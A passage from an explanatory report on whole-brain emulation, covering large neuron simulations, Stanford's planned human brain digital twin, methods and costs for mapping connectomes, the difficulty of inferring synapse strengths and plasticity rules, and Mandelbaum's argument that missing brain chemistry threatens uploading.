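The wiring is also an estimate. The Allen Institute supplied data on cell types and on the connections between areas, but the largest piece of rodent brain imaged finely enough to trace its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, so, Schons writes, rodent models have to assume which neurons connect to which. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulator effects and detailed sensory input. He thought that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same computer, but warned that running a model "does not mean that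 such a model is complete or accurate."

### Stanford's digital twin

The newest large project is a "digital twin" of the human brain, which Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026. Researchers will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, rather than build a brain from parts. They plan to collect the data over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants, as Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

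The participants will do the same tasks in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to about a millimetre, but it is slow. A wearable helmet measures neurons' magnetic fields with millisecond timing, but it is poor at locating their source. In the first of ten planned campaigns, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The researchers hope the model will eventually predict, for example, where to intervene in a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state.

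An earlier Stanford twin, described by Bai (2025) in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, covers the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision and predicts how its neurons respond to images. The human project will have no comparable recordings of single neurons. Its researchers' "super-resolution" hypothesis is that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can record. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the expected detail as "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings."

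There is good reason to doubt this hypothesis, at least at the level of single neurons. Researchers have identified about 16,000 cells in one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, and a great many different patterns of activity among them would add up to the same signal. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that non-invasive methods lack the detail that emulation needs. Testing the hypothesis will also be difficult, because recordings from inside human brains come only from patients in clinics and cover tiny volumes.

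Even if the project succeeds, the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The team plans to train it on data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one of them.

### Why neuron counts mislead

The projects look very different depending on which column of this table one reads.

| Project | Neurons | Neuron model | Speed | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's early rat column | 10,000 | Multi-compartment | 10 times slower than real time | Statistics on rat cell types |
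| Neurogrid | About 1 million | Analogue circuits | Real time | Chosen by the user |
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 9 to 10 million | Multi-compartment | Up to 32 times slower | Data on cell types and links between areas |
| SpiNNaker | About 1 billion (capacity) | Point neurons | Real time | Chosen by the user |
| IBM's cat-scale model | 1.6 billion | Point neurons | Much slower | Approximation |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 times slower | One man's MRI scans |

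Zanichelli and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer by scoring models from 0 to 3 on several dimensions. They say there are ten, although their table of criteria lists eleven. Seven concern biology, and a model that scores 3 on all seven counts as a minimal brain emulation by their definition. A model at the bottom of the scale has random wiring, a single type of neuron, fixed connections and no neuromodulation, and it covers much less than one brain area.

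The other four dimensions concern what the model does: how complex its behaviour is, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether it copes with unfamiliar situations, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. No model scored highly on every dimension, and some properties did not appear in any model.

The two recent very large simulations can be scored on some of the biological dimensions from the wording of the survey's criteria, though these are not the survey's published scores. The model by Lu and colleagues would get a 2 for covering about the whole brain and a 2 for its point neurons. The Fugaku model would get a 3 for its multi-compartment neurons but only a 1 for coverage, because it stops at the cortex. Both would get a 0 for plasticity and a 0 for neuromodulation, and adding more neurons would not change those scores.

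Wiring shows the problem most clearly. Of all the possible links between the 23,863 voxels in Feng's scans, only about 0.72% were present, which comes to

$$23{,}863^2 \times 0.0072 \approx 4.1\ \text{million}.$$

The network has 47.8 trillion synapses, nearly 12 million for every link the scans detected. Lu and colleagues filled in the rest using random sampling and general rules about brain tissue. Repeating the sampling would produce another network with the same size and statistics but different connections between individual neurons. Both networks would fit the scans about equally well, and neither would contain any memories stored in Feng's own synapses.

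The fruit fly model built by Philip Shiu and colleagues has about 675,000 times fewer neurons than the Digital Brain, but its wiring is much closer to an emulation's because the connections come from a map of a real fly's brain.

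## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

The fruit fly map behind Shiu's model began as 21 million electron microscope images, which Davi Bock's laboratory took at the Janelia Research Campus, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software traced the neurons through the images and made millions of errors. Researchers at more than 50 laboratories, helped by public volunteers, spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting them, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*. A human brain has more than ten million times the volume of a fly's.

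### Why the images must be so sharp

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. To tell two such fibres apart, a scan needs several voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, across each of them. Neuroscientists usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, so it can't separate the thin axons in a bundle. Even 10-nanometre voxels are too coarse to show gap junctions, the direct electrical links between some neurons, which are about 2 nanometres wide.

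Resolution is expensive because the number of voxels grows with the cube of sharpness. For a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres and voxels of width $d = 10$ nanometres, the number is

$$N=\frac{V}{d^3}=\frac{1.2\times10^{24}\ \text{nm}^3}{(10\ \text{nm})^3}=1.2\times10^{21}.$$

Voxels twice as wide would cut this to an eighth.

The images also have to be nearly free of gaps. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. If software follows the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.99% of the time, the chance of getting through all 50,000 without a mistake is $0.9999^{50{,}000}$, or less than 1%. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

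### Slicing the brain for electron microscopes

Every method that reaches this resolution across a whole brain starts by killing the animal. Technicians pump chemicals through its brain to fix the cells in place, then remove the brain. Fixation ends all brain activity, but it also stops the tissue from changing, so imaging can take years.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes stand out. In some microscopes the electron beam has to pass through the sample, so technicians use a diamond knife to cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Other microscopes image the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer, and image the new surface. A knife typically removes 25 to 100 nanometres at a time, and an ion beam removes 5 to 20. Unlike slices collected on tape, the shaved layers are destroyed and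 can't be imaged again.

The fastest commercial microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can collect 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million including downtime and sample changes. If each averaged 200 million, 20 microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. This is a projection, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Six simpler microscopes took six months to image one cubic millimetre, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024).

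Electron microscopes produce greyscale images of shapes. They show that a synapse exists and how large it is, but not which receptor proteins it contains. Those proteins help determine how strongly the synapse acts.

### Enlarging the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can resolve it, using a gel that swells in water, similar to the absorbent material in nappies. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a version sharp enough to trace wiring.

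They fixed a mouse's brain with a solution containing one ingredient of a swelling gel, sliced the brain, and chemically anchored the cells' proteins to the gel. Heat and chemicals then broke down the tissue's own structure so that it could stretch with the gel. A second swelling gel brought the total enlargement to about 16 times in each direction, and a dye that binds to all kinds of protein made the cells visible. Their microscope could resolve about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth, which, divided by 16, is roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue.

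To test the images, two people traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in total, without seeing a fluorescent marker that revealed the true paths. They took one wrong turn. They also found 259 of 289 dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many excitatory synapses sit. This is accurate enough to study circuits, but an upload missing a tenth of its spines would lack many of the original's connections.

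Expansion's great advantage is that fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the same tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that reveals some gap junctions. They also trained a network to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining needed.

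Nobody has expanded and traced a whole mammalian brain this way. A human brain enlarged 24 times would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up. Collins and colleagues found no established way to cut it, before or after expansion, without losing tissue.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

If every neuron had its own visible label, software could recognise the same axon on both sides of a damaged slice. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a system from the non-profit E11 Bio. Each neuron makes a random combination of 18 protein tags, and antibodies stain the tags in different colours. There are $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible combinations, about one for every 270 neurons in a mouse's brain.

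Barcodes can be useful without being unique, because a shared one causes trouble mainly between neurons that touch. Using 25 tags would give about 34 million combinations, so a neuron connected to 4,000 others would have about a 1 in 8,400 chance of sharing its barcode with one of them. In a human brain, about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, which matches the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues. Position and shape could be enough to tell many of these neurons apart.

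Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. Viruses usually deliver the genes, and one of the better viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The neurons also have to be alive to make the tags, so a person who wanted to be uploaded using barcodes would need gene therapy in nearly every neuron before death. The method would not work on brains that are already preserved.

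### X-rays

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the tissue needs far fewer cuts. The best sources are synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense beams. Researchers have used them to distinguish individual synapses at a resolution better than 40 nanometres, but only in small samples under special conditions.

An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain using X-rays, with 300-nanometre voxels. It has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. Each voxel would have 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, so the images could show where cells are and where large bundles of fibres go, but not which neurons connect. The collaboration has no current plans to resolve synapses.

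| Method | Resolution | Speed | Molecular information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | About 4 nm within a slice; slices usually 30 to 45 nm thick | 100 to 200 million voxels a second for a 91-beam machine | Very little |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | 17 million voxels a second | Chosen proteins, and potentially barcodes |
| X-rays | Below 40 nm in small samples; 300 nm for the whole-brain project | 1 mm³ a minute at 300 nm | Little so far |

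### Tracing and proofreading

Once software has aligned the images, a neural network predicts which voxels belong to the same cell. It can make a split error, which breaks one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, which joins two neurons into one. A human proofreader looks for both kinds of error by following neurons through the images.

The work per neuron depends heavily on the animal. The 33 years spent on the fly come to about half an hour per neuron, assuming working years of 2,000 hours. In the human sample described below, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. A mouse pyramidal cell (the main type of output neuron in the cortex) can take 40 hours, which covers only the nearby part of its axon.

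### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Size of the map | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons; ten individual worms and one composite | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 neurons | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | Whole central nervous system | Complete |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 1 mm³; about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 neurons |
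| Human, temporal cortex | 1.05 mm³; about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses | 104 cells at first release |

The first worm map, published in 1986, combined images of several worms. Researchers took over ten years to trace it by hand, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes a map of the connected brain and nerve cord of a single male fly. This helps emulation because the cord carries commands from the brain to the legs and wings. Larval zebrafish come next in size. Several groups have imaged their whole brains, but proofreading was still under way in late 2025.

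According to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*, researchers cut the mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, into more than 25,000 slices. The sample makes up 0.2% of the brain and was still the largest of its kind from a mouse as of September 2025. A follow-up project aims for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2%. It will run for five years and produce about 10,000 terabytes of data, according to Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning*.

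In October 2026, The Transmitter reported that Bock, who now has $19 million to widen access to the technology, would rather build a service for smaller, comparative projects than look for another "Mount Everest" to map.

The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Its volume was 1.05 cubic millimetres, about 0.00009% (one part in 1.1 million) of a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and it produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place, which is roughly right, and 0.000001% in another, which is far too low.

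### What a map costs

The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends the trend to about $1 by 2030.

That trend is a poor guide to mammals, because it compares animals with small, simple neurons. Schons writes that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. He calculates that to map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

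In 2023 the British research charity Wellcome estimated the cost of a complete map of a mouse brain's wiring. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. Payne's breakdown of the same estimate adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells automatically. He says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, but these figures give a share between 86% and 95%.

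Newer AI tracing could make proofreading much cheaper. In 2025 Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, which joins fragments into many candidate neurons and uses a second network to pick out those shaped like real neurons. On one set of high-quality images, it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold. If Wellcome's proofreading bill fell by the same factor, it would be about $80 to $250 million. Automatic tracing would then cost more than proofreading, although Payne expects more efficient software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper.

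Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the "low hundreds of millions." The lower estimate depends on expansion and barcodes as well as PATHFINDER. Expansion and barcodes have worked together only on small pieces of tissue, so the higher estimate seems safer.

Even an 84-fold improvement would be far too little for a human brain. According to Schons, proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 working years, which a large organisation could manage. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would take nearly nine million working years. Human-scale mapping therefore needs software that works with almost no human checking. AI is improving quickly enough to make that plausible, but the tissue would still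 need imaging.

### How long a human brain would take to image

Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At the same speed, one microscope running without a break would need

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000\ \text{mm}^3}{0.001\ \text{mm}^3}\times6.5\ \text{hours}=7.8\times10^9\ \text{hours}$$

for a human brain, or about 900,000 years. The total could equally be 900,000 microscopes working for one year.

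That experiment used a standard laboratory microscope. ExA-SPIM, a microscope developed at the Allen Institute, illuminates expanded tissue with a thin sheet of light and can collect voxels about 56 times faster. At that speed, the total falls to about 16,000 microscope-years.

However, ExA-SPIM is fast because it images large areas with coarse voxels. Collins and colleagues calculate that even after 24-fold expansion, each voxel would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original tissue, which is probably too coarse to trace every neuron. The figure of 16,000 therefore assumes optics that keep ExA-SPIM's speed and match LICONN's detail. The assumed speed may also be too high. They give ExA-SPIM's throughput as 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day, which at its finest voxel size is only about 14 times LICONN's rate and would mean about 65,000 microscope-years.

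The table compares these figures with other projections.

| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 | 200 million voxels a second, year after year |
| Fast transmission electron microscope | 140 | 333,000 | No downtime |
| LICONN as tested | 370 | 890,000 | The speed of one small experiment |
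| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 7 | 16,000 | Fast optics with much finer detail |
| Lattice light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | 5 | 11,400 | Two methods that nobody has combined for this purpose |

Collins and colleagues worked out the last of these, which uses a very thin sheet of light and dissolves each layer of gel after imaging it. At their price of $300,000 per microscope, imaging a human brain in one year would take about $3.4 billion worth of microscopes. A government or a large company could afford that, but the estimate leaves out tissue preparation, staff and computing. Reading many proteins or barcode tags also takes several rounds of staining and imaging, which adds time. Schons includes more of the pipeline and extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions.

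Storage would be a large but probably manageable problem. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. But existing compression methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to as little as about 19 million terabytes. A facility that compressed its images as they arrived would never have to store the full amount.

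### Why nobody can scan a living brain this way

A scanner that left the brain unharmed would make uploading far more attractive, but each known way of looking inside a living brain fails for a physical reason:

- **Electrons** cannot get through more than a thin slice of tissue.
- **X-rays** can, but sharper images need higher doses of radiation. Damage from the dose limits resolution to roughly 10 nanometres even in frozen samples, and no living brain could survive it.
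- **Light** scatters. Microscopes that work in living brains resolve about 1,000 nanometres and see only about a millimetre deep.
- **MRI** reaches the whole brain safely, but its signal weakens as the voxels shrink. The finest voxels are about 100,000 nanometres wide, or 10,000 times too wide in each direction.

Light microscopy has come closest, with a technique called LIONESS that has reconstructed living brain tissue in three dimensions at the nanoscale. But Tavakoli and colleagues write that LIONESS has not been accurate enough to trace circuits synapse by synapse, and it also doesn't solve the problem of depth.

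A living brain also moves with each heartbeat and breath, enough to disturb electrode recordings during surgery, and its synapses can change within minutes, so a slow scan would mix different states of the same brain. A scan that took one day would have to collect about $1.4\times10^{16}$ voxels a second, some 70 million times the sustained rate of a 91-beam electron microscope. A more selective scanner might record only the connections, but no known signal could carry even that much detail out through the skull without harming the tissue.

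A non-destructive scan may still be possible despite these obstacles. Tiny devices like those Chalmers imagined could scan from inside the brain, so the skull would not be in the way, but nobody has built them. Any method now in development would destroy a person's brain before anyone could check whether the scan had captured enough to run a copy.

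## Turning a wiring map into neurons that work and learn

A computer could not simulate a brain from a finished connectome alone, because the equations for each neuron and synapse require numbers that a wiring map lacks. The map does not give the strength of each synapse, nor does it show the receptor types, which determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell and how long the effect lasts. It also omits the ion channels that control whether a cell fires steadily, in bursts or not at all, and the chemical signals that switch a circuit from one mode to another.

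### Why recordings leave the numbers open

Researchers could record a living brain and adjust the unknown values in a model until its activity matched the recording. But many different sets of values can match the recording equally well, even with two neurons.

Suppose the map shows that neuron A excites neuron B. In a very simple model, B's firing rate is

$$r_B = w\,r_A + b,$$

where $w$ is the strength of the synapse and $b$ is the rate at which B would fire without A, which depends on B's ion channels. A researcher records A firing 10 times a second and B firing 20 times a second. All three rows of this table fit the recording exactly.

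| $w$ | $b$ | B in the recording | B if A falls silent | B if A fires 20 times a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 25 |

A longer recording helps only if A's rate changes independently of everything else that affects B. Suppose the animal wakes up, and A's rate rises to 20 while B's rises to 40. These rates fit a strong synapse ($w=2$, $b=0$). They also fit a synapse half as strong ($w=1$) if waking releases a chemical that raises $b$ from 10 to 20.

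The same thing happens in larger models. *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) describes two connected populations of neurons with matching activity. Their activity determines only the sum of the squared coupling strengths onto each population. If that sum is 3, squared strengths of 1 and 2 fit the activity as well as 1.5 and 1.5 do.

A wiring map removes some of the ambiguity. In an example from *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017), a three-neuron circuit and a four-neuron circuit produce nearly the same measured influence of one recorded neuron on another. The map would show which of the two circuits was present.

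In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested how much ambiguity remains once the wiring is known. They trained an artificial "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which stood in for the brain. The student had the same connections as the teacher but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the connectome often did not constrain the dynamics enough.

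Neurons with very different ion channels can also behave alike, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated 200 versions of a small circuit that controls a four-legged gait. The wiring stayed the same, but the strengths of the ion currents varied up to fivefold. Simulated neuromodulation reliably switched the circuits from a gallop to a trot by changing which neurons fired in bursts. It had to adjust each neuron based on its state at the time, because neurons that look identical can respond differently to the same modulation. A model fitted to a brain at rest could therefore match it well and still respond wrongly to stress, sleep or a drug.

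### Stimulating neurons, and why that won't work for a whole mammal

In the two-neuron example, silencing A shows which row of the table is correct. Experimenters can silence neurons in real animals with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using the connectome to choose targets and then measuring how strongly each neuron influences the others. Researchers have proposed doing this for the whole nervous system of *C. elegans*.

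Researchers may not have to measure every cell. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity in their networks, and their theory helps choose which ones to record. But their networks were artificial and performed specific tasks. Even a small subset of a human brain's neurons could number many millions.

Stimulation is also a stricter test of a finished model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025) compares standard trained networks with networks that obey biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted what happens when an experimenter interferes with the circuit.

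Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's nervous system. In mice, researchers have used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent marker brightens when a cell is active, to follow about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain. They captured roughly one image a second, which is too slow to time individual spikes, since each lasts about a millisecond.

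Electrodes are fast enough to record each spike, but they only detect nearby cells. If one probe recorded 1,000 neurons, a mouse would need 70,000 probes and a human 86 million, and that many probes would destroy the tissue they were meant to record. Chemical signals are harder still to record, because fluorescent sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording human brain activity at the level of single cells will probably never be feasible.

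Researchers will therefore have to infer an upload's missing numbers mostly from the preserved brain, using rules learned from other animals. In worms, fish and flies, they can collect wiring, molecular labels and activity from the same individual and train a model to predict one from the others. They would then apply the rules to a mammal's scan. This assumes that the rules carry over between species, or that experiments on small pieces of mammalian tissue can correct them.

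Learning everything from recordings instead of modeling the biology looks even less practical. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that, even for the roundworm, a highly predictive model of this kind would need almost ten times as much data as now exists.

There is some reason for optimism about predicting what neurons do from their wiring. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) found that such predictions are more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains. A whole-brain fly model built largely from wiring has also predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

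### Synapse size and strength

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*. They studied thin slices from the area of mouse cortex that processes touch. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes how they put glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, made one fire and measured the voltage change in the other. They also filled both cells with dye, marked every place where the cells appeared to touch, and used an electron microscope to find and measure the actual synapses.

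Researchers found a linear relationship between a synapse's size and its strength. Electron microscope images already show a synapse's size, so modellers can estimate its strength without extra scanning.

It was not obvious that this would work. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* (2017) describes earlier recordings in rats in which connection strength varied 20-fold. The researchers had attributed most of the variation to differences in how reliably synapses release neurotransmitter, which an electron microscope does not show directly.

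The evidence that a synapse's size predicts its strength is still thin, and an upload would have to rely on that relationship trillions of times. An earlier thesis version of the work, *Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), reports on 10 pairs of neurons with average responses of 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts. The correlation between total synapse area and response was 0.73, so size accounted for about half of the variation in response. With only 10 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.93.

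All of those pairs were also excitatory neurons in the upper layers of one cortical area. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) explains that recording from pairs usually captures only one or a few connections per cell, so widening the sample is slow.

Measurements in brain slices may also be inaccurate about the absolute strengths of synapses. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (2023) reports that temperature and the calcium level in the surrounding fluid affect neurotransmitter release. The rule could still be good at ranking synapses from weak to strong, with a correction for conditions in a living brain.

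### Four timescales of change

Even correct synapse strengths describe a brain at only one moment, because synapses change while the brain is running. Scientists know less about the slower changes than about the faster ones.

| Process | Timescale | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations, though the necessary detail is in dispute |
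| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to seconds | Simple models fit experiments well |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to days | Several rules, each of which explains some experiments |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Poorly characterised |

Researchers can check models of how a neuron's voltage changes over milliseconds, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, against electrode recordings with more than 10,000 measurements a second from a single cell. But they still disagree about how many compartments and ion channel types each simulated neuron needs.

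**Short-term plasticity.** A synapse that has just fired may respond more weakly or more strongly to the next spike. The average response is

$$R = n\,p\,q,$$

where $n$ is the number of sites that can release neurotransmitter, $p$ is the chance that each one does so, and $q$ is the effect of one release. Take two synapses with four sites each. One has $p=0.25$ and $q=0.6$ millivolts, the other $p=0.75$ and $q=0.2$ millivolts, so both produce an average of 0.6 millivolts. If a second spike arrives before any site has refilled, the average response is

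$$R_2 = n(1-p)\,p\,q,$$

which is 0.45 millivolts at one synapse and 0.15 at the other. They have equal strength for single spikes but a threefold difference in a rapid burst.

In the widely used Tsodyks–Markram model, which works on this principle, each spike depletes a pool of resources that recovers over time. To use it, a modeller needs to know a synapse's release probability as well as its strength. Synapse size may help estimate both, because larger synapses also tend to release more reliably, according to the review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2020).

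**Long-term plasticity.** The standard timing rule strengthens a synapse if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens it if the order is reversed:

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t>0\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t<0\end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in strength, $\Delta t$ is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the change, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ are typically tens of milliseconds. This rule doesn't explain why the effect also depends on the cells' firing rate and whether they fire in bursts. More elaborate versions are based on combinations of several spikes or on the calcium that enters the synapse.

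**Rewiring.** Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. A model that includes this rewiring has to keep updating the connectome it started with.

The rules for slow change are hard to measure because researchers need to see the same synapse before and after it changes, and to know what happened to it in between. The microscopes that measure synapses most precisely work on dead tissue, so they capture each synapse at only one moment. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not learn as they would in an animal. The changes also involve long chains of chemical reactions, gene activity and newly made proteins, few of which are visible in living tissue.

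Synapses change size spontaneously too. The 2020 review notes that this casts doubt on whether individual synapses are stable traces of memory, and that some newer theories locate memory in the wider pattern of connections. If those theories are right, an upload could tolerate errors in the strengths of many individual synapses, but it would also need to reproduce whatever process preserves the pattern as the synapses change.

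### What a frozen emulation could do

A frozen emulation does not need the slow rules, because it keeps every long-term connection strength at its scanned value. If its fast dynamics were correct, it could see, speak, follow an argument and recall the original person's childhood, since these abilities use connections that already exist. It could probably also keep a phone number in mind for a few seconds, through ongoing neural activity and short-term plasticity.

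Once that activity died away, the number would be gone. The emulation would resemble a person with severe amnesia who can hold a conversation but does not remember it an hour later. Many people with amnesia can still learn physical skills through practice, but a frozen emulation couldn't learn a new job and might not even learn to control a virtual body that differed from its old one. Nobody knows how long it would stay coherent, because real brains also use slow changes to keep their activity within healthy limits.

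An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the right person and then drift, forming habits and memories in ways the original never would have.

### Mandelbaum's argument

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that the missing biology threatens the whole project. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A full upload has to reproduce a person's intelligence, personality and conscious experience.
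2. Emulation seems easier than other routes because its builders would only have to copy the brain's functional parts, without understanding the whole. The usual candidate for those parts is the connectome.
3. The connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones, many other chemicals and even the electrical links between neurons.
4. These omissions affect both how neurons work and how people feel and behave.
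5. At least some of the mind therefore depends on what lies below the level of whole neurons. Either smaller parts carry out the mind's functions, which Mandelbaum calls "subneural functionalism", or consciousness requires the brain's particular biology, which he calls the biological theory.
6. Subneural functionalism would mean that an emulation needs far more data, perhaps an unmanageable amount. The biological theory would mean that software could not be conscious at all.

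There is strong evidence that chemicals affect the mind. Mandelbaum cites research showing that every neuron and synapse in the roundworm's connectome is subject to neuromodulation. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome.

This shows that wiring is not enough, but few people who work on emulation think it is. Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected to need a level of detail somewhere in a range that extends to ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations, and the 2025 standard for a minimal brain emulation includes neuromodulation.

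The step from "chemicals matter" to an unmanageable amount of data is weaker. If an emulation needed one byte for each neuron's sensitivity to each of 200 chemical signals, 86 billion neurons would require about 17 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. One byte for every molecule in a brain, most of them water, would come to about $4\times10^{25}$ bytes, or 2,500 times the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Mandelbaum's evidence supports something like the smaller figure, because a pill changes someone's mood by raising the level of a chemical throughout the brain, without anyone having to put its molecules in particular places. Measuring those 200 sensitivities in every neuron would still be extremely hard.

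The biological theory is a different kind of challenge, because more data would not answer it. One argument for it, from the philosopher Ned Block, relies on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue afterwards points to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can report, and therefore that consciousness cannot simply consist of information being available to the rest of the mind. Other philosophers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

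He also argues that an upload without consciousness might be useless as a worker. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might have no motives, and perhaps no beliefs either. This argument is a serious problem for a model that leaves out the chemistry of motivation, but it is less convincing against an emulation that copies the chemistry's effects on every neuron. If the simulated neurons are driven by the same causes as the biological ones, they will send the same commands to the simulated muscles, whether or not the upload feels anything.

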